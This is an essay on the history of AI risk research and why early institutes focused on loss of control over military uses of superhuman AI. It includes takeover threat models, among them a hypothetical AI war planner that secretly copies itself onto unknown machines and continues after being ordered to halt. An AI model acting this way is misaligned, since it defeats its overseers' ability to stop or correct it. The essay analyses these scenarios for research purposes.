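# Why AI risk researchers studied loss of control more than military uses of superhuman AI

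## What imbalance was noticed in 2015, and among whom?

Research on the long-run dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) began in a few small institutes. Their staff wrote mainly about loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system that pursues its own goals. They wrote much less about the possibility that a government would use an advanced AI system that still obeyed orders to wage war. In August 2015, a funder that had just begun to spend money in the field noted this difference in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) and judged that the less-studied danger might matter just as much.

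GiveWell is an American organisation that advises donors on where their money does most good. It ran the Open Philanthropy Project, the funder in question, with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The project became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and in November 2025 it announced that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In March 2015 the project had made AI a priority in its programme on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very great harm across several regions of the world, which humanity may survive. The August document was an early product of that decision. GiveWell labelled it a "shallow overview", meaning that staff worked on it for a fixed time and checked it less thoroughly than a charity recommendation.

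### The two classes of danger

GiveWell took the case for worrying about loss of control from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book argues that machines able to do most human intellectual work may soon improve their successors, causing a rapid rise in ability called an intelligence explosion. This would produce superhuman AI, which outperforms people at most intellectual work, including strategy, research and hacking. AI that does so by a very large margin is usually called superintelligence. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world without effective opposition.

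What happens next depends on the system's goals. Bostrom argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, even a trivial one such as making paperclips, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and remove whoever might interfere. Humans might interfere, and they live on resources the machine could use, so it could drive them extinct without malice. This could happen even if the machine understood what people would have liked, because it would still pursue the flawed goal they gave it. Researchers looked for a remedy in alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity want.

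GiveWell found this plausible but "highly speculative", and noted that it seems to require a system that reasons across many domains and acts as an agent, choosing actions by scoring their likely consequences. Narrower systems, or tools that only answer questions, might come first and change the world before loss of control became possible.

GiveWell discussed the other class of danger under the heading "Peace, security, and privacy". Neither requirement is as strict for these dangers, because people supply the goals. The shortest-term example was governments using machine learning to sift surveillance data, and another was cyberattack. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised the funder, had pointed out that a small group with AI tools might hijack cars and other internet-connected devices and use them as weapons.

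GiveWell listed abilities that might let a rogue agent overpower humanity, such as programming, strategic planning, social influence, cybersecurity and research. It then applied the same list to a government that had these abilities. In the most relevant example, an advanced AI system might improve or even automate the management and strategy of a country's armed forces. A rival's expectation that this would happen could destabilise relations between states, including nuclear deterrence.

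GiveWell did not spell out the steps, but they are easy to infer. Deterrence holds while each nuclear power believes it could still strike back after an attack. A government that expects its rival's AI to locate its missile submarines or break into its command network may stop believing this. It then has a reason to act before the rival's system is ready, so the harm could come before the AI exists.

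GiveWell's summary called such dangers "intentional misuse", meaning harm caused by people who deliberately use AI for harmful ends, rather than by an AI that does not do what its makers want. The word "misuse" fits a terrorist better than the nuclear example, in which both governments may sincerely think they are defending themselves. A more exact term is "military use of superhuman AI", meaning a state's deliberate use of such AI for command, strategy, weapons research, cyber operations or coercion, while the AI still obeys it.

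### One war, three cases

Suppose a country at war launches a drone that crosses the front, recognises a radar truck and destroys it without anyone approving the shot. The drone is an autonomous weapon, which means it selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. It needs only narrow AI, which is good at a few tasks, and an army could field it long before any machine could do a general's job.

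Now suppose the same country has an AI planner that outperforms its entire general staff. The planner finds holes in the enemy's networks, designs a better missile and plans a campaign that ends the war in nine days. The generals read the plans, change some of them, and could switch the system off at any time. This is military use of superhuman AI, and technically nothing has gone wrong. The result may still be a disaster for the losing side, and perhaps for every other country, since the winning government can now dictate terms to anyone. Better alignment, in the sense of a closer match with the makers' wishes, would not help, because the system already did exactly what they wanted.

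In a different version of the war, the planner has orders to win and works out that a ceasefire would prevent that. It copies itself onto machines the generals do not know about and carries on after they order a halt. This loss of control is now a problem for both governments.

An obedient AI planner can later escape control, for instance if a government afraid of losing gives it powers it should not have. But working out how to keep the planner obedient does not explain what a state will do with it. GiveWell also remarked that automated strategy has different implications from autonomous weapons.

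### The finding and its source

In a passage hedged almost throughout, GiveWell wrote that its "understanding" was that this second class of dangers had "not been a major focus" for the most active organisations, among which it named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). These dangers seemed to have received less analysis and debate than loss of control, though GiveWell thought they seemed "potentially as important".

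According to a note, the passage is based on a conversation with Dario Amodei, a scientific adviser to the funder, who reviewed the section and approved the paragraph. GiveWell also credited him by name with the stronger opinion that the military example might be one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI, and potentially among the most challenging to address. Amodei had been a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford in 2013. The copy on the funder's own site, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists him as a research scientist at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese internet company. According to an editor's note there, the funder has since updated its thinking on the subject. Amodei went on to co-found and lead the AI company Anthropic, and he has continued to discuss the theme. The Decoder's *Anthropic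 CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* covers his views on strategic decision-making by AI and fully autonomous weapons.

So the best-known statement of the imbalance is one informed person's impression, and GiveWell cited no count of papers or projects to support it. The impression was probably sound about MIRI and FHI. Amodei had met with MIRI's leaders in October 2013 to argue about their strategy. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that GiveWell's research staff included Luke Muehlhauser, until recently MIRI's executive director, and Nick Beckstead, a former FHI employee. GiveWell did not say whether either of them checked the paragraph, but at least one of them would probably have noticed a false claim about their old employers.

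The judgement about importance has much less support. GiveWell ended the overview with questions for further investigation, and one was how the risk from intentional misuse compared in size with the risk from loss of control. "Potentially as important" meant that nobody had done the comparison. Amodei's remark about difficulty also weighs against the rest of his opinion. Funders of this kind choose causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little effort a problem already receives), and a danger can score well on two of these and badly on the third. This is relevant to the funder's later choices.

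### Who "the most active organisations" were

MIRI, in Berkeley, California, was formerly called the Singularity Institute. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom directed FHI at Oxford. GiveWell also listed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston and a new hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, but had no budget figures for these three.

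GiveWell relied on MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) for MIRI's income. Its figure for FHI came from *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead's (2014) write-up of an interview with the manager who ran much of the daily business of both FHI and CSER. FLI's spending appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

| Organisation | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
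| MIRI | $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014 | 4 full-time technical researchers (March 2015) |
| FHI | About £700,000 a year, which GiveWell gave as about $1 million | 12 staff, 9 of them researchers (April 2014) |
| CSER | £60,000 in seed money and a further £24,000 (April 2014) | 3 founders, all with other full-time jobs, and a part-time manager |
| FLI | $2.9 million spent in 2015, most of it passed on as grants | Almost all volunteers |

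The two institutes that GiveWell named had about thirteen researchers between them, and not all of these worked on AI. FHI also published on human enhancement, brain emulation and the Fermi paradox. According to Beckstead, only Bostrom and one colleague could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while the others faced fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders. CSER had not yet started its research programmes. In a field this small, a subject could go unstudied simply because none of a dozen people picked it up, even if nobody had rejected it.

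MIRI acknowledged in its 2014 review that there are "forecasting and political challenges as well", but said it had chosen to specialise in the technical problem of aligning superintelligence. Muehlhauser had explained why at the October 2013 meeting, in a transcript that MIRI (2014) published. He said that nobody else would do the technical work, that academics took it more seriously than strategy research, and that it attracted abler people. Meanwhile, FHI and other groups had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work, including strategy research. This left the question of what states might do with superhuman AI mostly to FHI. When asked what FHI would do with about £3 million more, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned very detailed evaluations of specific risks, such as synthetic biology, nuclear war and surveillance. He listed nuclear war as a separate subject and did not mention what AI might do to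 deterrence.

Other records from these years fit what Amodei told GiveWell. MIRI listed the titles of the fifteen strategic analyses and five strategy papers it produced in 2014, and none mentions war, armed forces or rivalry between states. MIRI's (2014) summary of the October 2013 meeting lists twelve disagreements among the participants, on matters such as whether a question-answering AI would be easier to build safely and how to interest academics. None concerns governments, although Amodei attended. A list of disagreements would leave out anything everyone agreed on, so this is weak evidence on its own.

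The vocabulary of the field may have mattered too. These organisations cared above all about existential risk, but in January 2014 MIRI and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, discovered that they defined the term differently. Karnofsky had taken it to mean events that would wipe out the human race more or less at once. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser meant anything that made humanity fall drastically short of its potential. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), the confusion took up much of the first nine pages of the transcript. The wider sense, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, has become standard. The definition affects whether military uses count as existential risks. A war run by obedient machines might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild, which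 makes it a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If the winner used its planner to rule the world permanently and badly, humanity could survive, and the result would count as existential only under the wider definition.

FLI was the newest of the four organisations, founded in May 2014, and soon had the most money to give away. Elon Musk promised it $10 million in January 2015, the Open Philanthropy Project added $1,186,000, and that July FLI announced awards to 37 teams, worth about $7 million over up to three years. The winning projects' titles roughly indicate what the wider research community was then offering to study. Many concern verification, robustness, or teaching machines human values. One mentions weapons. Heather Roff, of the University of Denver, received $136,918 for that project, about 2 per cent of the total, to study "meaningful human control" over lethal autonomous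 weapons, which were also the subject of an open letter FLI helped to organise that year. No title mentions military strategy or deterrence, though the largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a strategic research centre whose remit was broad enough to include both.

Titles and meeting notes only show what people chose to write down. Some of those involved may have thought about AI and war but kept quiet because they saw an information hazard, which is a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as an idea that makes a weapon or an arms race more likely.

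## How much was written about military uses of superhuman AI before 2024?

The published record mostly supports Amodei's impression. By the end of 2023 several people, including some at MIRI and FHI, had written about states and superhuman AI, but most of them wrote about the race to build it. They feared a race mainly because a hurried developer might neglect safety and lose control of the AI, so even papers about arms races tend to focus on loss of control. The record contains only a few scattered paragraphs about what a government would do with a system that obeyed its orders.

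### Arms races in the early papers

The subject is older than either institute. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote a conference paper on nanotechnology and international security that also covered AI. AI researchers often credit him with coining "artificial general intelligence" in that paper. Tomasik (2013) recommended it in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* as an overview of arms races in both technologies. Gubrud argued that the remedy was for nations to give up some sovereignty, admit inspectors and grow into a single security system.

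In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman considered whether regulation could slow AI research. Some writers wanted such rules, to leave more time for making intelligent machines safe. Others replied that rules would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman asked how far the nuclear comparison holds. He treated rivalry as an obstacle to careful development, and arms control as a way to gain time for safety.

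Two years later Shulman, then at MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong, who later worked at FHI, discussed military matters in much more depth in an extended abstract for a book on the intelligence explosion. They argued that an intelligence explosion could upset the balance between leading powers because it would speed up all weapons research at once. They did not think the threat was "primarily" the use of AI in combat. Drones, they argued, do not upset the balance, because a state that lags a little can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

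Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes research fifty times faster and one state gets there six months before its rival. In those six months it does 25 years of research, as much time as passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and the first missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Shulman and Armstrong noted that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so a gap of months or years between competitors would not be unusual. They thought a lead of many technological generations was far more likely than a lead of one to let a state "safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals". Keeping its monopoly would then take far fewer lives and resources than the United States would have needed to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949.

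This argument about military use covers both weapons research and deterrence. It also assumes that the leader could field new weapons before a rival catches up, which Shulman and Armstrong did not defend in their abstract. An army can't use a new design until it has been tested and manufactured and crews have learned to operate it. If that takes three years, a rival six months behind may have its own intelligence explosion long before the leader can disarm it.

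Shulman and Armstrong then turned from what the winner would gain to the risk of an accident. They argued that competitors would take more risk than humanity would want, because everyone would bear the risk of a disaster in development while the winner would keep most of the benefits. For example, more computing power would let AI systems think faster or run in more copies, but people could no longer supervise them in detail. Shulman and Armstrong announced a mathematical model of such a race, which calculated the risk of accidental catastrophe from the number of competitors, the randomness in how long development takes, the rate at which a developer can trade safety for speed, and how strongly each competitor prefers that the first AI be safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later published a race model as *Racing to the Precipice*. The 2011 model has no term for the chance that one competitor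 attacks another, or for what the winner does after the race.

Shulman and Armstrong also gave accidents priority in their ethical discussion, because accidents could cause extinction, which even a nuclear war probably would not. They wrote two sentences about how a national monopoly on AI could have permanent consequences, such as totalitarianism.

Tomasik, who wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, was more certain that states would take control. He expected the US military to confiscate an advanced project from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead of them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an intelligence explosion that nobody saw coming or developers who fled to a safe country. He thought a government in control might mishandle the technology because it did not understand the risks, or might use AI and robots for totalitarian ends. He wrote that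 international hostility would worsen both problems and make countries "more inclined to use AI as a weapon".

Tomasik did not describe what such use would look like. Most of the essay is about ways to avoid the race, such as better verification, stronger international institutions, trade and less nationalism. He was not very hopeful about treaties. He quoted the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. He also quoted the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that a ban on AI-driven weaponry would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. Tomasik suspected that research like MIRI's had higher expected value than work on international cooperation, but he suggested the latter to donors who did not want to fund MIRI.

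The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the race to build advanced AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, and reported the conversation in a 2010 paper that Tomasik quotes. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

### States in Bostrom's work

*Superintelligence*, which GiveWell used for its account of loss of control, is more about power than war. In the preface, Bostrom lists the main subjects: how fast an intelligence explosion would go, what forms and powers a superintelligence would have, what strategic choices the machine itself would make once it had a decisive advantage, and how to control it.

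Bostrom discusses states as competitors and as historical examples. According to a reader's online summary of his book's fifth chapter, posted as *Superintelligence* (2020), he held that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage at the end of the Second World War. It could have used its nuclear weapons to establish a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, but held back because such a war would have done too much moral, economic, political and human damage. Bostrom also pointed out that conspirators about to seize power have to fear being overthrown by a smaller group of insiders.

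These are good questions to ask about a government that owns an obedient superhuman planner. Would the costs still restrain such a government if victory were quick and nearly bloodless? In the summary, however, Bostrom used the American government of 1945 as evidence about what might keep a machine intelligence from taking over.

His fourteenth chapter discusses races between projects. Tomasik took from it the argument that competition makes the resulting AI less safe, because competing teams cannot share what they learn about controlling it. Tomasik objected that the teams would not share what they learn about making AI more capable either, which would slow everyone down, so he was unsure of the net effect. Both men were asking how rivalry affects safety work.

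In a later paper explicitly about policy, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) asked what governments should give more weight to if superintelligence were coming. One answer was avoiding catastrophic failures of global coordination. Their examples include a cheap "doomsday device" that a superintelligence might make easy to invent, a race in which developers cut safety research, and a contest between jurisdictions to offer the weakest protection to artificial minds. They did not list a war fought with superintelligence.

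They also suggested that it might be wise to prefer a path that gives a state or other actor a decisive strategic advantage, so that this actor could stabilise the world if coordination was about to fail. Similarly, Shulman and Armstrong had suggested in 2011 that powers with an early lead might use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Both papers present overwhelming power under human control as partly a remedy. That may be right, but it depends on who holds the power, and governments that expect to be subject to it might fight to prevent anyone from gaining it.

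A footnote by Bostrom and colleagues shows how their method could leave out such fights. They wanted advice that many different actors could accept. They imagined circumstances that give A more reason to harm B, and B more reason to harm A. One could turn this into a general recommendation to attack each other more, but nobody would want everyone to follow it, so they would leave it off their list. That is sensible for a list of advice, but it would be a serious mistake when predicting what governments will do, because a government with a reason to strike first may do so whether or not anyone likes the general rule.

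### War in the Oxford agenda

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and a research associate at FHI, recognised the military problem most fully. At a 2017 conference of effective altruists in Boston, he called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" and warned that superhuman AI in strategically relevant domains could profoundly destabilise international politics. The following year he published *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a 53-page research agenda. Amodei was among those he especially thanked for their help.

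Dafoe named great-power war, possibly nuclear, as one of four sources of catastrophic risk. He wrote that advanced AI might create large first-strike advantages, sudden shifts in power or new means of destruction, any of which could tempt a state into a preventive war. It might also make a crisis more complicated and escalation too fast for people to manage, so war could start without anyone intending it. These mechanisms are very close to GiveWell's worry about deterrence.

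The passage is two sentences long and has no references. For loss of control, the next item on the list, Dafoe cited Bostrom's book, an essay by Yudkowsky, a reading list on existential risk and the *Racing to the Precipice* model. He used footnotes freely in the agenda, which has 118 of them, so the difference may indicate how little there was to cite. He also wrote that scholarly attention to the AI revolution as a whole remained "negligible".

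Seven pages of the agenda deal with international security. They begin with near-term challenges such as autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyber operations, on which Dafoe recommended defence scholars including Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. For the longer term he mainly posed questions, such as how a state might take control of AI companies, whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and whether an international agency could set safety standards, inspect laboratories, or develop the most dangerous AI itself. His main stated worry about races was that safety may require great caution before anyone deploys a powerful system, and competitors will feel pressure to be less cautious than they should.

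Defence scholars wrote about war with the AI available at the time, and the risk researchers who wrote about superhuman AI said little about war. Dafoe came closest to joining the two subjects when he asked, in a research agenda, whether one leading state could "stabilise" the world on its own without risking catastrophe. He listed this as a question for future research and did not try to answer it.

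### Five people in a room, October 2013

Conversations may show what people were thinking about more directly than papers, which pass through editors and reviewers. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei attended MIRI's strategy meeting in October 2013. Military use isn't on the published list of their disagreements, but one exchange in the 62-page transcript touches on it.

Yudkowsky asked whether anything could still go wrong if Karnofsky had an object that worked exactly as he wanted and was as transparent as he liked. Karnofsky replied that it obviously could, "if the wrong person gets their hands on it" and wants the wrong things. Yudkowsky asked, "Okay, any other ways?", and Steinhardt turned the conversation to how to choose research problems.

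Karnofsky named the danger of an obedient, well-understood system in the hands of someone with bad aims. This is a fair description of misuse, and some military uses would fit it too. The danger got one sentence, but that doesn't mean Yudkowsky thought it unimportant. He was looking for failures that a designer might overlook, and this danger may have seemed too obvious to discuss.

In MIRI's transcript, states come up several times in other roles. Karnofsky observed that governments had sometimes taken control of dangerous technologies, and he counted this as one way people had managed to be careful with them. He also thought powerful people would listen once someone told them a technology had military implications. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians would understand the alignment problem, but he could imagine prominent AI scientists getting something like $100 million by saying the country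 needed AI against terrorists.

Yudkowsky also imagined waking up to the news that the US National Security Agency had been running a secret project on "Friendly AI", MIRI's term for aligned AI, and was far ahead of MIRI. He said he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on the problem. He did not go on to discuss what an intelligence agency might do with a friendly superintelligence.

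This meeting is limited evidence of what the participants thought about military uses. MIRI transcribed only "much of" the conversation and edited it, partly for privacy. Karnofsky, who called the meeting, kept returning to three questions: whether developers must build safety in from the start, whether MIRI should work with academics, and whether its research agenda was any good. Discussing war would have been a digression. Less than two years later, Amodei and Steinhardt gave GiveWell its examples of military use and misuse, so their silence on the subject in October 2013 is little evidence of what they thought then or soon afterward.

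### A verdict from 2023

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) made the broadest published judgement in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They found that research on global catastrophic risk had, "with only a few exceptions", paid relatively little attention to how military uses of AI could lead to catastrophe. The field's discussions of AI usually concerned future systems developed outside the defence sector. In a note, they name three exceptions: a work by Alexey Turchin, a chapter on self-improving AI by Turchin and David Denkenberger, and a general essay on AI and existential risk by Karina Vold and Daniel Harris.

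Researchers had studied older military technologies and drawn lessons for AI, and Maas and colleagues did not claim that the field had ignored armed forces altogether. In a 2015 report for MIRI, Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe studied electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed armies as well as civilian life.

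Maas and colleagues were concerned that such studies work by analogy. The Baruch Plan helps explain why rivals reject international control, but not whether an AI system could find a submarine, or how a government would behave if it suspected that its rival's system could.

They took up that kind of question themselves, suggesting that cheaper autonomous naval drones might track missile submarines and so make a first strike look more attractive. They noted that the technology might not need to be in service to be dangerous, because a rival's beliefs about it can be enough to cause a rushed or mistaken decision.

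But the chapter covers existing and near-term military AI. Maas and colleagues set artificial general intelligence aside, though they warn that its risks could be especially significant in a military context. Their finding therefore does not directly confirm what GiveWell wrote about superhuman AI, since a field could neglect today's military AI because it was busy with more powerful systems. The papers by Shulman, Tomasik, Bostrom and Dafoe support GiveWell's claim more directly, because they concern more powerful systems and still contain little about how those systems might be used in war.

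### What was left to work out

Together, the works cover each of the main military uses at least partly, but they leave a large question open about each one.

| Subject | What the works offer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Command and strategy | Dafoe lists strategy and bargaining among the abilities that may become superhuman | Whether commanders could check or overrule a planner much better than they are while a war is going on |
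| Weapons research | Shulman and Armstrong argue that a lead of months could become one of many generations | How quickly a state could turn designs into working forces |
| Deterrence | Dafoe names first-strike advantages and preventive war | At what point a threatened state would attack, and what would reassure it |
| Conduct of the state that is ahead | Bostrom and colleagues suggest it might stabilise the world | What terms it would impose, and whether anyone could make it give the power up |

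The open questions depend on one another. If turning designs into military forces takes years, a threatened rival has time to negotiate or catch up, but also to attack. If the leading state could credibly promise to limit its demands, the rival would have less reason to attack. None of these writers analyzed the whole sequence.

The evidence for this imbalance is largely testimony. GiveWell relied on one adviser. Maas and colleagues relied on their own reading, which they were well placed to do as specialists, and supported their claim by naming three exceptions rather than counting publications. Dafoe was arguing for a new field, so he had a reason to call it neglected. Still, these accounts come from different places and years, and they agree with the published texts.

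A count of papers, grants or staff by topic would be firmer evidence, but the result would depend on what counts as military research. Shulman and Armstrong's abstract discusses an arms race and describes how one state might disarm another, but the only output of its model is the risk of an accident. The imbalance before 2024 looks moderate if this work counts, but very little remains beyond scattered passages if papers must examine what a state does with AI that obeys it.

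## Why did theories of a rapid intelligence explosion leave war in the background?

Early researchers had an argument for writing little about war, although they seldom presented it as one. They thought a single AI system might overtake everyone else within days or weeks. If nobody knew how to make that system do what they wanted, it would hardly matter which government owned it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom defended the steps in different places, and in order they run as follows:

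1. An AI that is good enough at AI research improves itself quickly.
2. The first system to do so gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Its goals then settle the future.
4. Nobody yet knows how to set those goals.
5. So who owns the system matters less than whether anyone can control it.

### From self-improvement to control

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from that idea. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how fast an explosion would likely be in 2008, and MIRI published their exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view as being that an AI would probably go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week.

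Bostrom was less definite in *Superintelligence*. He thought the takeoff, his term for the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, would more likely take hours to months than decades, but he could not rule out a slow one. He wrote the speed of improvement as dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's ability, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve.

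In one of Bostrom's examples, outside developers double a system's ability every 18 months. Eventually the system contributes as much to its own improvement as the developers do, and its share keeps growing. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as capable. He offered this only as an illustration, and he assumed that improvement gets easier as the system gets better.

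Whether such growth produces a single winner depends on how far apart the competitors are. Bostrom looked at six technologies the superpowers competed over, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and estimated that the runner-up was 1 to 60 months behind. A takeoff lasting a week would be over before a rival even a month behind had begun its own. Even a takeoff lasting a year might give the leader a decisive advantage. Suppose a system needs nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month point.

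Yudkowsky used a payoff table to explain why a system with the wrong goals would try to take over. Sharing technology and trading might be worth 10 units to it, and taking over the universe 1,000. Bostrom pointed out that people with the same opportunity have reasons to hold back. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, and leaders hesitate to take drastic steps because revolutions often disappoint those who start them. A machine might have neither kind of caution, which would make a machine with a decisive advantage more dangerous than a government with one.

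In the debate, Yudkowsky came close to stating the conclusion when he discussed AI developers who wanted their systems to promote libertarianism or social democracy. He thought projects run at that level of competence would destroy the world whichever ideology the founder chose. He added that promoting an ideology this way would not be a good idea even if it worked as intended, "but that's a separate ...". This second problem, an AI that faithfully serves one faction, is close to the danger Amodei later described to GiveWell.

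Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid fights over whose values to build in. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He expected competent and altruistic projects to cooperate more easily if they all shared this neutral goal. He did not explain how to get a government to cooperate if it wanted its own values to prevail.

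### Victory without a war

Hanson called races for a technology that might let one side dominate "total tech wars". Yudkowsky disliked the phrase and replied that a winner-take-all scenario does not imply destructive combat or any sort of military conflict. Hanson answered that if everything is at stake, it doesn't really matter whether the winners shoot you or starve you to death.

Ten years later, Turchin and Denkenberger gave a similar explanation for the shortage of work on militarisation in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018). Researchers typically assumed that the first superintelligent AI would be so much stronger than any rival that it could win with very small interventions, such as subtle actions over the internet, which most authors would not call military action. Many also assumed that a superintelligence with military power would use it carefully.

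Turchin and Denkenberger disputed both assumptions. They argued that an AI might arm itself before it was clever enough to foresee the consequences. If several AIs appeared, each would make the world harder for the others to predict, and a war between two of them could be catastrophic. Even a quiet victory would not seem quiet to the losers, because they would lose all influence over the future. Most of their chapter is about AIs that arm themselves for their own ends, not governments with obedient systems. But the same two assumptions would discourage work on governments, because a state that can win without a fight and will use its power carefully doesn't look very dangerous.

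Their explanation fits Yudkowsky better than Bostrom. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. He thought a powerful state might try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, kidnapping, threats or military conquest, and might destroy any it could not acquire. In a race between two nations, the one behind might launch a desperate strike, and the leader, expecting this, might strike first. He wrote that "the clash could be bloody" if both were powerful states.

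He still considered these clashes the lesser danger. He wrote that most of the expected harm from competition comes "not from the smashup of battle but from the downgrade of precaution", by which he meant the damage that rivalry does to safety work. He did not estimate how much harm a war might do.

Bostrom also had a practical reason to plan for a world without much government involvement. Small groups have the most influence when states have not noticed the subject, or when early work can change how states get involved. He suggested that activists might therefore concentrate on these cases even if they thought states were more likely to end up in charge. A researcher who followed this advice could think the military would probably take control of AI and still spend little time studying that outcome.

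Bostrom's fifth chapter briefly considers a human government with overwhelming superiority. If one nation could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage, a first strike would be "a lot more tempting" than it was in 1945. Bostrom then considered a nation that used propaganda to persuade the others to disarm. If its aim was to give everyone a fair and representative world government, he was not sure there would be any convincing moral objection. A nation with worse intentions could use the same methods, and he wrote only that the result would depend on the kind of world order it created.

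### Eight hours or a month

This argument depends heavily on the size of the lead. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined 1,000 teams, each succeeding at a random time within a single year, and estimated that the first would typically succeed about eight hours before the second.

If a thousand teams each start a takeoff at a random time in the same year, their start times divide the year's 8,760 hours into 1,001 gaps, which average about 8.75 hours. (The median, which Turchin and Denkenberger said they were giving, is nearer six hours.) If a takeoff lasts a week, about nineteen other teams will start theirs before the first team finishes.

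Ten teams spread over a year leave 11 gaps, which average 365/11, or about 33 days. If the first team needs a week for its takeoff, it would finish before any other team started in roughly five cases out of six. If the 10 teams were spread over ten years, the average gap would be about 11 months.

So the calculation can support one dominant power or many, depending on two numbers that nobody knew. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledged that most AI teams were working on narrow AI, which makes the figure of 1,000 look far too high. But real teams don't succeed at independent random times, because they read each other's papers and sometimes spy on each other. Alexander Graham Bell and a competitor filed their telephone patents within two hours of each other in 1876. An AI team that heard of another team's takeoff might also start its own before it was ready.

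Bostrom expected the gap between the leading AI and the second to grow, because improvement would become easier for the leader. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that progress in intelligence may follow a logarithmic law, so each further step would be harder and the second system would catch up. Turchin and Denkenberger expected a slower takeoff to produce more AIs of similar strength, which would then invest more in destructive weapons and less in subtle ways of changing an opponent's will. If they are right, researchers who assumed one overwhelming leader overlooked the most violent cases.

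### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supported Bostrom's judgement about precaution with a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

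The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. This costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

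s = µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

This holds while µ is smaller than en. Above that point every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated that when enmity and µ are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five. Surprisingly, if each of two teams at enmity 1 knows its own capability, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances.

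As in the 2011 version, the model includes rivalry only as a cause of accidents and leaves out war and coercion. A reader in an online discussion, *AI arms race*, remarked that the same payoffs would fit a race for superweapons in which the losers live as second-class citizens of a peaceful empire. The formula allows for this, since a team that expects such treatment would have a high e, but the only effect of a high e is to make the team hurry.

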